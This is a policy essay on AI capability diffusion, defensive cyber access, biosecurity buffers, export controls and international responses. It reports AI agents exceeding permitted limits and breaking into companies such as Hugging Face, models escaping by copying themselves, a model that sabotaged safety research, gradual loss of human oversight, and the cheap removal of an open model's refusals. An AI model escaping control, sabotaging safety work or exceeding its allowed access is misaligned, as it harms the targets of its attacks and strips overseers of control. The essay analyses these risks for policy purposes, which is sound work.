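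### Saxe's case for wide access

In *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, Joshua Saxe (2026) argues that keeping the best models from the public makes everyone less safe, because defenders outnumber attackers, own far more computing power and can check their software before they release it. In Saxe's view, defenders also have more room to improve with AI, since a skilled and well-funded team of attackers can already break into any organisation it likes without it.

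Restrictions, he adds, mostly affect defenders rather than attackers. Attackers tend to avoid closed models, where specialist teams watch for abuse. They can instead use open-weight models, which are only a few months behind, and train them further for attacks. Defenders follow the rules and have their requests refused. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders had run into high refusal rates across the leading models.

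Saxe would make the full hacking ability of closed models widely available, with monitoring and quick action against abuse. He also wants American companies to release stronger open-weight models. He admits this would help some attackers, but worries more about Chinese models running commands on most servers in democracies.

Saxe wrote this on 1 July, and events in the autumn support part of his argument. Most of the increase in attacks exploited the ordinary weaknesses that he wants defenders to use AI to fix. His observation that AI had not transformed attackers' operations looks weaker after October's rise in attacks by AI agents.

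If he is right that skilled teams gain little from AI, most of the benefit goes to less skilled attackers and to those who want to hit many targets at once, as ARTEX users did.

The weakest step in Saxe's argument is his expectation that defenders will adopt AI quickly because they are already losing. Axios' *OpenAI launches plan to protect critical infrastructure from AI cyberattacks* (2026) describes operators of essential services that have long lacked the money, staff and time to improve their security. Saxe himself says that what matters is who adopts the new abilities, how and how fast. His case is strong for a company like Mozilla, which can search its own code and send the fix to its users, but much weaker for a small-town water utility.

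### Who gets the defensive models

OpenAI gives some defenders, but not the public, access to its hacking models. Its Daybreak programme, which began in May, has had two levels of access since August. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* describes a Blue level, which covers general-purpose models for work such as reviewing code, analysing malware and responding to incidents, and a Red level, which adds models that OpenAI has trained specially for hacking.

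The difference is large. Shivam's *OpenAI expands Daybreak with GPT-5.6-Cyber model as AI cyber breaches surge* reports the results of an internal OpenAI test that used advanced requests, such as combining several flaws into one attack or getting around a login.

| Access | Model | Requests completed |
|---|---|---|
| General public | GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.5% |
| Daybreak Blue | GPT-5.6 Sol | 2% |
| Daybreak Red | GPT-5.5-Cyber | 57.3% |
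| Daybreak Red | GPT-5.6-Cyber | 95% |

For this kind of work, having Blue access is almost the same as having no access. The test doesn't measure the everyday tasks that Blue is for, but defenders sometimes need a working exploit to show that a flaw is serious. TechCrunch, as relayed by The Vanguard USA, reported that security researchers complained that Blue's limits leave them worse equipped than attackers who use open-weight models with the guardrails removed.

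OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, the model behind the Linux research, to selected Red customers on 5 November. Security teams at Mozilla, Palo Alto Networks and Cisco were among the first users. OpenAI says the model went outside its permitted limits in 0.07% of test runs without added safety instructions, compared with 5.51% for GPT-5.6-Cyber. This matters because agents attacked real companies during tests over the summer. However, OpenAI will learn more from customers' real work than from its own test.

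OpenAI also set up a $1 billion programme for defenders with few resources. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) gives priority to water and electricity suppliers, state and local governments, smaller banks, non-profits and the maintainers of open-source software. Help Net Security's *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak for defenders* (2026) points out that the money is credit for OpenAI's own products. OpenAI aims to have defenders use the credit within six months. It would pay for more than 800 scans like the one of Linux, so computing is unlikely to be the main constraint. OpenAI acknowledges that access helps only people with the training and support to use it. It has started a pilot with an organisation that shares security information among American public bodies, but hasn't said how many defenders the first group includes.

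The programme started late for the capability that prompted it. On 27 August, more than 100 companies warned of a "narrowing window" for defenders, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Pledges $1bn to Bring its AI Cybersecurity Tools*. GLM-5.3's weights were already public when OpenAI announced the $1 billion on 3 September. Large companies in Anthropic's Project Glasswing had been using Mythos Preview since April, but many small utilities got their first offer of subsidised help after the buffer for that level of ability had ended.

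Access also depends on where defenders are. The programme began in the United States, and OpenAI said only that it intended to extend it to "partner countries". Under a separate offer, every verified American government body can get Blue access at half price, and those OpenAI approves can get Red at full price. The ARTEX attacks reached well beyond the United States. Defenders outside these programmes can use open-weight models, as Hugging Face did in July, but attackers can use the same models, so defenders get no head start.

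### Biology: a slower defence

Attempting a biological attack is slow and expensive, which favours defenders. But once one attack succeeds, a contagious pathogen spreads without further work by the attacker, and defenders have billions of people to protect. The COVID-19 vaccines were the fastest ever developed, but almost eleven months passed between the publication of the virus's genome in January 2020 and the first authorisation of a fully tested vaccine that December. Most of the world waited longer for one.

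That period also begins only when an outbreak does. Defenders can look for the software flaws that an attacker would find, but they can't prepare a specific vaccine against a pathogen that nobody has seen. They can use the buffer for measures that work against many diseases. Toner suggests screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment, improving disease detection, and developing broad antiviral drugs and a universal flu vaccine. She says she isn't an expert and means these as a sketch. A government with enough money could stockpile masks fairly quickly, but scientists have pursued a universal flu vaccine for decades.

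Toner thought the buffer for AI that helps novices make known pathogens had already begun by early 2025. She cited OpenAI's statement that its models were "on the cusp" of giving meaningful help. The best test so far, a randomised trial published in 2026, found no such help. Hong and colleagues had 153 novices attempt laboratory work with or without an AI model. Of those with a model, 5.2% completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without.

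This is good news about the mid-2025 models used in the trial, but the evidence is limited. The percentages represent only four successes among 77 people and five among 76, so the 95% confidence interval for the model's effect is wide, from a drop of about 10 percentage points to a rise of about 7. A 7-point rise would double the success rate. No published trial of this kind appears to have tested 2026 models. The participants were also novices, so the result is weak evidence about how much a model would help a trained biologist who is missing one piece of expertise.

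If practical laboratory skill remains the main obstacle, defenders in biology have more time than the lag between closed and open-weight models suggests, though they also need more time. Acting on a forecast that turns out to be a year or two early, as Toner's may have been, does little harm in biology, because masks and detection systems would be useful in a natural pandemic anyway.

### AI systems acting on their own

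Toner excludes this danger from her argument. She writes that people have long experience with criminals using new tools, but none with machines more capable than themselves.

Defenders have time to prepare for misuse because attackers get a dangerous capability later than frontier developers do, but a misaligned frontier model has the capability from the start. Most of the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July were copies of a model that nobody outside OpenAI could use, so no outside defender could prepare for it. The delay before a capability spreads gives defenders time to prepare only for similar faults in later developers' models.

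Some of the defence would be ordinary computer security. Brockman says the July agents combined unknown flaws with login details that had leaked onto the internet, and a human attacker could have used both. If a model copied itself to outside computers, defenders would also have to find the copies and cut off their computing power, money and accounts. The developer, cloud companies and governments would have to cooperate, perhaps within hours. Mengesha finds no explicit triggers or response plans in the current safety frameworks for a model that escapes but can't improve itself. Somebody would have to decide whether to shut down servers that paying customers were also using, and that would be much easier to settle beforehand.

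Defenders would want help from the most capable AI available, but that AI might have the same fault as the system they were tracking. Wijk and colleagues had this problem when they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to study the July attack.

Bernardi and colleagues consider a slower loss of control, in which no AI escapes. Companies, governments and armies hand over more decisions because AI seems to make them better or more cheaply, until people can no longer check the results. Requiring human approval offers little protection if the person approving a decision can't judge it or has got used to agreeing with the AI, and neither does an audit if only another AI can follow the records. The paper therefore counts research into making AI act as people wish, even when they can't supervise it, among the defences. This is the alignment problem again, so much of the defence against this danger is to end the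 safety delay itself.

### Comparing the lag with the work

The times in the table are rough, and most come from a single case. The four-to-seven-month lag applies only to hacking and general ability, because nobody has measured the lag for biology.

| Task | Time needed | Does it fit into four to seven months? |
|---|---|---|
| Write a fix for one software flaw | Days or weeks | Yes |
| Patch what a large scan finds | About five months for Linux, at the early rate | Barely |
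| Get fixes onto neglected machines | More than two months for some Plex users; possibly years for old equipment | Often not |
| Develop and authorise a new vaccine | Almost 11 months at best, from the start of an outbreak | No |
| Agree who would shut down an escaped model | Unknown | Perhaps |
| Solve alignment | Unknown | Unlikely |

Defenders need protections that help whichever capability comes next, such as good backups, separate networks, closing unused accounts and watching for new diseases. If they treat each buffer as a separate project, the next capability will arrive before they have finished with the last one. If protection takes a year and the lag is five months, they will always be working on something that attackers already have. Toner warns that even general protections could fail if AI advances so fast that several new threats arrive within a few years, and she is not optimistic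 about that case.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on the day it announced the $1 billion programme. If the lag holds, an open-weight model with similar hacking ability will appear between January and April 2027. OpenAI wants defenders to have used up the credits by March.

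## Can the spread be slowed or safety be sped up?

Slowing the spread of dangerous capabilities would give defenders more time, and developing safe methods sooner would reduce how much time they need. BlueDot Impact lists six responses to the argument, four of which aim at the incentives in premise 3.

| Response | What it involves | Premise it attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Nonproliferation | Slowing the spread of dangerous capabilities | 5 (fast spread) |
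| Deterrence | Penalising deployments that endanger everyone | 3 (externalities) |
| Assurance | Letting rivals check that nobody is cutting corners | 3 (race to the bottom) |
| Awareness | Informing the people who decide what to deploy | 3 (misjudgment) |
| Sharing | Promising the losers part of the winnings | 3 (winner-take-all competition) |
| Speeding up safety | Finding affordable safe methods sooner | 4 (late safety) |

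None of the six directly weakens premise 1 or 2, which adaptation is meant to do. In the formula *S* − *D*, adding a month to the diffusion lag *D* helps as much as taking a month off the safety delay *S*. Governments have mainly tried to increase *D*, by controlling chips, closed models and, most recently, open weights.

### Chips

Training a leading model takes tens of thousands of advanced chips, so a country that can't buy or make enough of them has to train with less computing power. The United States restricts sales to China of the best chips and the machines that make them. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) reports that by 20 October no released Chinese model was thought to have used 10^26 calculations in training, and that the largest had used about a fifth of that. Colville estimates in *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra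 used roughly 10^26.

At the rate of algorithmic progress that Kembery cites, a fivefold shortage of computing power should put Chinese developers almost 20 months behind. The measured lag is only four to seven months, so the size of the chip shortage is a poor guide to how long the controls delay them.

The controls also have gaps. The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party found that China lawfully buys large numbers of advanced AI chips, uses others through cloud services, and remains the largest market for chipmaking equipment.

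The United States both loosened and tightened its chip export controls in 2026. The government decided to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China. Tang and Tran (2026) say in *A Changing Export Control Landscape* that this helps Chinese companies make up for their lack of computing power in the short term. On 16 November, the government tried to close the cloud route, through which Chinese customers rent chips in other countries. Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that companies now need a licence to ship advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil, unless they have their headquarters in the United States. Part of the route stays open if those American companies rent their chips to Chinese customers. The same week, President Trump suggested that Nvidia might sell its newer Blackwell chips to China in two or three years.

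Just Security concludes that export controls may delay the spread of AI capabilities but can no longer determine who leads in AI. A delay would be enough to address the risks of diffusion, provided that someone uses the time to solve the safety problems.

### Closed models

A government can also restrict exports of the models themselves. In January 2025, the Biden administration issued a rule that, according to King & Spalding, required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 calculations. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* explains that the rule kept these weights out of some countries. In most others, only companies based in the United States or a close ally could store them, in data centres with strict physical security, cybersecurity and staff checks. The rule exempted open-weight models. The Trump administration rescinded the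 rule in May 2025.

The government's next attempt was much more abrupt. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny all foreigners access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, because of a possible jailbreak of their protections against hacking. Lawfare calls this the first time the United States applied export controls to an AI model rather than chips. Anthropic couldn't tell which of its users were foreign, so it switched the models off for everyone.

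According to the National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*, the order took the form of an unpublished letter. A second letter on 26 June gave some "trusted partners" access, and Fable 5 became available again on 1 July with extra safeguards. Later in July, Mythos 5 was still open only to approved American institutions.

The episode shows that a government can withdraw a closed model almost at once, but withholding one keeps a capability from the public only until someone publishes an equivalent. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the day after the order, and that model was only about four months behind on short hacking tasks.

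### Once the weights are public

Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work after a model's weights are published, but only at the right chokepoints. The most obvious chokepoint is hardware, because users need it to run the model.

According to Lawfare, American officials considered such measures in the summer. One was an order that would make American companies liable for hosting Chinese models. Another was adding Moonshot AI to the Entity List, which restricts trade with companies that the government considers a security risk.

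The effect of a hosting rule would depend on the size of the model. Most people would have to rent access to Kimi K3, but GLM-5.3 would fit on about ten high-end consumer graphics cards, which a small criminal group could buy. The group could also rent from a company in another country. The rule would therefore mostly affect law-abiding American users, including defenders.

Licensing model weights raises a constitutional problem in the United States. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights count as speech and recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing scheme. Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel (2025), in *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity*, warn that export controls meant to stop the spread of biological weapons may be increasing the danger. For instance, a rule could stop a developer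 from discussing a dangerous result with foreign experts who could help assess it.

Just Security proposes assessing each model's risk and choosing a form of release to suit it, rather than trying to keep public information from particular countries. This moves the decision to before publication, the last point at which anyone can still make it. For the strongest open-weight models, that decision is mostly made in China.

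### China's draft controls

On 16 October, China's ministries of commerce and of science and technology proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the country's export-control list. The proposal would ban exports of six of the AI technologies and require licences for the other 17, according to the law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026).

The weights, source code and design of a large model would need a licence if the model met any one of three conditions:

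- it took at least 10^26 calculations to train
- it has at least two trillion parameters
- it ranks among the world's top ten on a measure such as performance, usage or safety.

The proposed bans cover AI that writes malicious code and changes it to avoid detection, if the AI meets set thresholds and could attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) also lists models trained on China's most sensitive data and high-performance agents for highly sensitive uses. AI that helps people find software vulnerabilities would need a licence. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) quotes the commerce ministry's explanation, which cites the danger that "non-state actors or malicious entities" will misuse the technology. The Chinese government, which has the most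 influence over open-weight models, is therefore making the misuse half of the argument.

The draft's easily measured conditions would miss the models that caused the most concern in the autumn. GLM-5.3 has 320 billion parameters, and ChinaTalk found no DeepSeek model above two trillion. A top-ten ranking could cover either company's models, but the draft doesn't name the rankings that count, so officials would have a lot of discretion. The draft exempts technology already in the public domain, which presumably includes ARTEX.

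ChinaTalk points out that the exemption also gives companies a reason to publish large models before the rules take effect. A proposal to slow the spread could therefore speed it up in the short term.

The effect of the controls depends largely on how officials treat open-weight releases under the final rules. The ministry proposes "automatic licences" for them, which the state newspaper Global Times, in *The 'technology export barriers' label cannot be pinned on China* (2026), describes as amounting to immediate approval upon filing. If so, the controls would barely slow the release of a dangerous model. Colville says the key question is whether the system will be extra paperwork or a new means of control. Thorbecke, in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)*, thinks Beijing is letting models flow while making clear that it can stop them.

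Part of the system is already in force. Since 16 October, exporters have had to register transfers of the listed technologies, including those already under way. The public consultation closed on 15 November, but on 3 December the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (2026) still described the controls as a proposal, in *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies*.

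### Deterrence

BlueDot Impact defines deterrence broadly, as any political, legal, economic or cultural penalty for putting the world at risk. A company that expected to pay for the damage it caused would have more reason to be careful. But penalties work poorly against misjudgment, because a company that wrongly believes its system is safe doesn't expect to be penalized.

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a military version in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They expect that if a state tried to dominate the world through superhuman AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, fearing that the state would either succeed or lose control of the AI. The rivals could start with spying and covert sabotage, move on to open cyberattacks and finally bomb data centres. Knowing this, no state would make the attempt. They call the result "mutual assured AI malfunction", after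 the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

The main reply is that nobody can reliably tell when a rival has gone too far. A missile launch is unmistakable, but an advance in AI may come from a better algorithm that outsiders can't see. Suppose there is a 2% chance in a given year that a rival is close to the forbidden point. Suppose also that spies would notice this 90% of the time, but would raise a false alarm in 10% of the years when the rival isn't close. About 84% of alarms would then be false, and a government that acted on one could start a war by mistake. The threat could also encourage states to hide their projects or strike early.

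Hendrycks and his co-authors recommend clearer rules of escalation and more openness about data centres, which would reduce false alarms. Even so, the threat works best against a few states with large, visible facilities. It can't stop a criminal with a downloaded model, and the authors rely on nonproliferation for that.

### Assurance

A developer has less reason to rush if it knows that its rivals aren't rushing either, but those rivals would have to prove it. Doing a training run of 10^26 calculations in 90 days takes roughly 32,000 chips, if each does 400 trillion useful calculations per second. Inspectors could find a facility of that size and measure its electricity use. But removing GLM-5.3's refusals took only about $4,400 of computing, which no inspector would notice. Rivals could therefore agree to limit large training runs and check compliance fairly well, but they couldn't check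 each other's safeguards in the same way. They also couldn't prove that a system was aligned, because nobody can yet measure that.

In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, for the industry to coordinate its pace, and for international cooperation. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for others, and OpenAI promised to match it. The evaluators could examine models before release, including internal models like the one behind most of the July attack on Hugging Face. But a foreign government would still have to trust evaluators whom an American company had let in.

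The United States and China have started talking about AI, though not yet about limits on it. In May, TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance* reported that the two presidents had agreed to begin a dialogue on AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said it aimed particularly to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reported that the governments agreed in September to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, and that the White House said the dialogue would meet by November.

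Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from a Russian state news agency, quotes Bessent as saying in November that work had begun on a channel the two countries were still establishing. He expected them to share good practice on testing advanced models before release. When Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump opposed global regulation of AI while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The Chinese account includes a promise of more cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports no major breakthrough. The two leaders expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

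In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist, says that for an incident channel to work, each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on which incidents to pass on, and would probably need technical staff to handle them. A likely incident would be an AI agent breaking into computers in the other country. A prompt warning could stop a government from mistaking an accident for an attack, but it wouldn't show that the other side was being careful. The exchange on testing comes closer to what BlueDot Impact means by assurance.

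Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks September's limited results may be close to the most that current relations allow. Chatham House is equally pessimistic about binding rules, but expects a crisis to make some of them possible, as the Chernobyl disaster did for nuclear safety. Governments could prepare texts and institutions now for such a crisis. This would help if the first crisis is serious but limited, but the rules would come too late if it is a catastrophe.

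### Awareness and sharing

Raising awareness takes the fewest resources of the six responses. The *International AI Safety Report*, the tests by AISI and CAISI, and the incident reports from OpenAI and Anthropic help developers better understand what can go wrong. In the earlier example of the unilateralist's curse, the chance that at least one of ten well-meaning agents would wrongly go ahead was 82%. Halving the typical size of their errors in judgment cuts this to 21%. The benefit is smaller if everyone relies on the same mistaken evidence, because their errors are then no longer independent.

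The effect of sharing information also depends on what the information is about. Armstrong and colleagues' race model predicts that developers usually take more risks when they know more about one another's capabilities. If a government institute publishes a model's dangers along with exactly how far the model is from the frontier, it could inform developers but also make them rush.

Sharing the gains would make losing less painful. In the simplest case of the same model, five teams with an enmity of 1 had a 60% probability of disaster. If a promise to share lowered enmity to 0.5, the probability would fall to 20%, and at 0.4 it would reach zero.

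A promise to share AI's benefits has to be believable, and the record so far is poor. BlueDot Impact mentions the Windfall Clause, a proposal that AI companies commit in advance to giving away part of any extremely large profits, and the commitments OpenAI made when it created a company with limited profits in 2019. OpenAI removed the limit on investors' returns when it restructured in 2025. Such a promise between states has even less to support it, because Trump doesn't want to share America's technological lead with China, according to VOA.

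Publishing model weights is the most common form of sharing today, and it conflicts with nonproliferation. It reduces the rewards of winning, but it also gives the model to people who want to misuse it. Sharing profits or access to a closed model avoids this problem.

### Speeding up safety

Safety research is the only response that targets premise 4, and it is the least politically difficult. But if researchers need the risky systems to solve the safety problems, technical work alone can't make safe AI very likely. BlueDot Impact suggests that limiting competition might almost be enough by itself, since developers who don't have to race would invest in safety to protect themselves, though it calls this claim debatable.

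AI could do some of the safety research. In the earlier example, the safety delay is 30 months and the diffusion lag is 12, so the high-risk period is 18 months. If AI doubled the speed of safety research alone, the high-risk period would shrink to 3 months. If it also halved the time that capabilities take to spread, the period would be 9 months. If half of the safety work couldn't go faster because it consisted of long trials or negotiations, even a tenfold speed-up of the rest would leave a safety delay of 16.5 months.

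In August 2026, Anthropic compared automated alignment researchers, AI systems that do alignment research, with 28 human researchers in work on ten target failures. Even a decisive win for the AI systems would be limited evidence that they can do alignment research well, because people had already chosen the ten failures, and much of the research consists of finding failures that nobody has noticed. A method that fixes a known fault in today's models may also not work on stronger ones.

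An automated researcher might also be untrustworthy. If it had a fault like that of MacDiarmid and colleagues' model, which sometimes sabotaged safety work, it could produce results that look good but leave the fault in place. People would have to check the results, and checking could become the slowest part of the research. Automated research therefore seems most promising for problems where a proposed solution is easy to test.

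### The case against restriction

Most critics of nonproliferation accept that AI can do harm but argue that restricting it does too little to prevent that harm and creates new dangers.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that restricting the spread of AI makes the world more fragile. Falling costs make restrictions harder to enforce, so a society that relies on them has a single barrier that will eventually fail. Restrictions also leave fewer developers, and if most products depend on a few models, one flaw can affect them all. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather build resilience through many separate defences that keep working when one fails.

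This is a strong objection to relying on permanent restriction, but a weaker one to Toner's proposal of a temporary delay used to build those defences. Openness doesn't guarantee variety either. The National Law Review reports that about 40% of new adapted models on Hugging Face are built on Alibaba's Qwen models, so a flaw in Qwen could also spread widely. Resilience helps least against an engineered pathogen, because the first failure could kill millions.

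American companies made the economic case for open-weight models in July, when officials seemed ready to restrict Chinese models. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations signed a letter supporting open-weight models. The Atlantic Council's *Why banning open-source AI is a bad idea* quotes the letter's claim that openness "may be one of the most important paths to AI safety and security". In a separate letter, the start-up investor Y Combinator and 178 founders and companies cited a survey in which almost half the founders used open-weight models in their products. Cybernews' *Open models promise cheaper AI. But can they keep it secure?* (2026) reports that the bank Revolut cut its coding costs by 90% when it moved 2,000 engineers to Chinese open-weight models.

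The best reply is from Tech Policy Press, which says the campaign "overshot its mark". It agrees that a ban would be a terrible idea, but doesn't think this exempts open-weight models from rules requiring developers to reduce foreseeable risks. Some signatories also profit from open models. Nvidia, for example, sells the chips that run them. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel similarly favor technical safeguards, preparation and new standards over a ban in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*

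Restricting open weights could lengthen the safety delay (*S*) as well as the diffusion lag (*D*), because outside researchers need those weights to study tampering, inherited faults and much else. A rule that added six months to *D* but four to *S* would shorten the high-risk period by only two months. Nobody has measured the effect of restriction on either one. Giving qualified researchers secure access to closed weights would reduce the added safety delay, but the companies would decide who qualifies.

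The critics' best example is Hugging Face, which had to investigate the July break-in with an open-weight model because of the safeguards on leading American ones. Supporters of restriction can reply that vetted access would have solved the problem without helping attackers. But Hugging Face needed help within hours, so a vetting system would have to approve defenders in every country before they were attacked. The example is good evidence that defenders need some capable model that nobody can switch off, but not that they need every model, however dangerous, to be public.

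The objection about power is the hardest to answer. If only a few companies and governments are allowed to hold the most capable systems, everyone else depends on their goodwill. The order of 12 June showed this dependence when a letter that the government never published cut off users around the world. President Macron of France warned that month that a country able to "turn off the switch" would harm both its customers and its own AI companies. BlueDot Impact acknowledges that a very centralised approach could lead to AI-enabled authoritarianism or fix bad values in place for a long time.

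Supporters of restrictions can reply that open weights spread power less than they seem to. Users keep the models they have downloaded, but a handful of companies still decide whether to publish the next ones, and Beijing may soon decide for them. Supporters can also propose narrower restrictions. Published criteria, a right of appeal and an expiry date would have made the June order much harder to abuse, and a rule could cover only models that had shown a specific dangerous ability in testing. These limits would reduce the risk of abuse but not remove it, because the same government would write the criteria and could change them.
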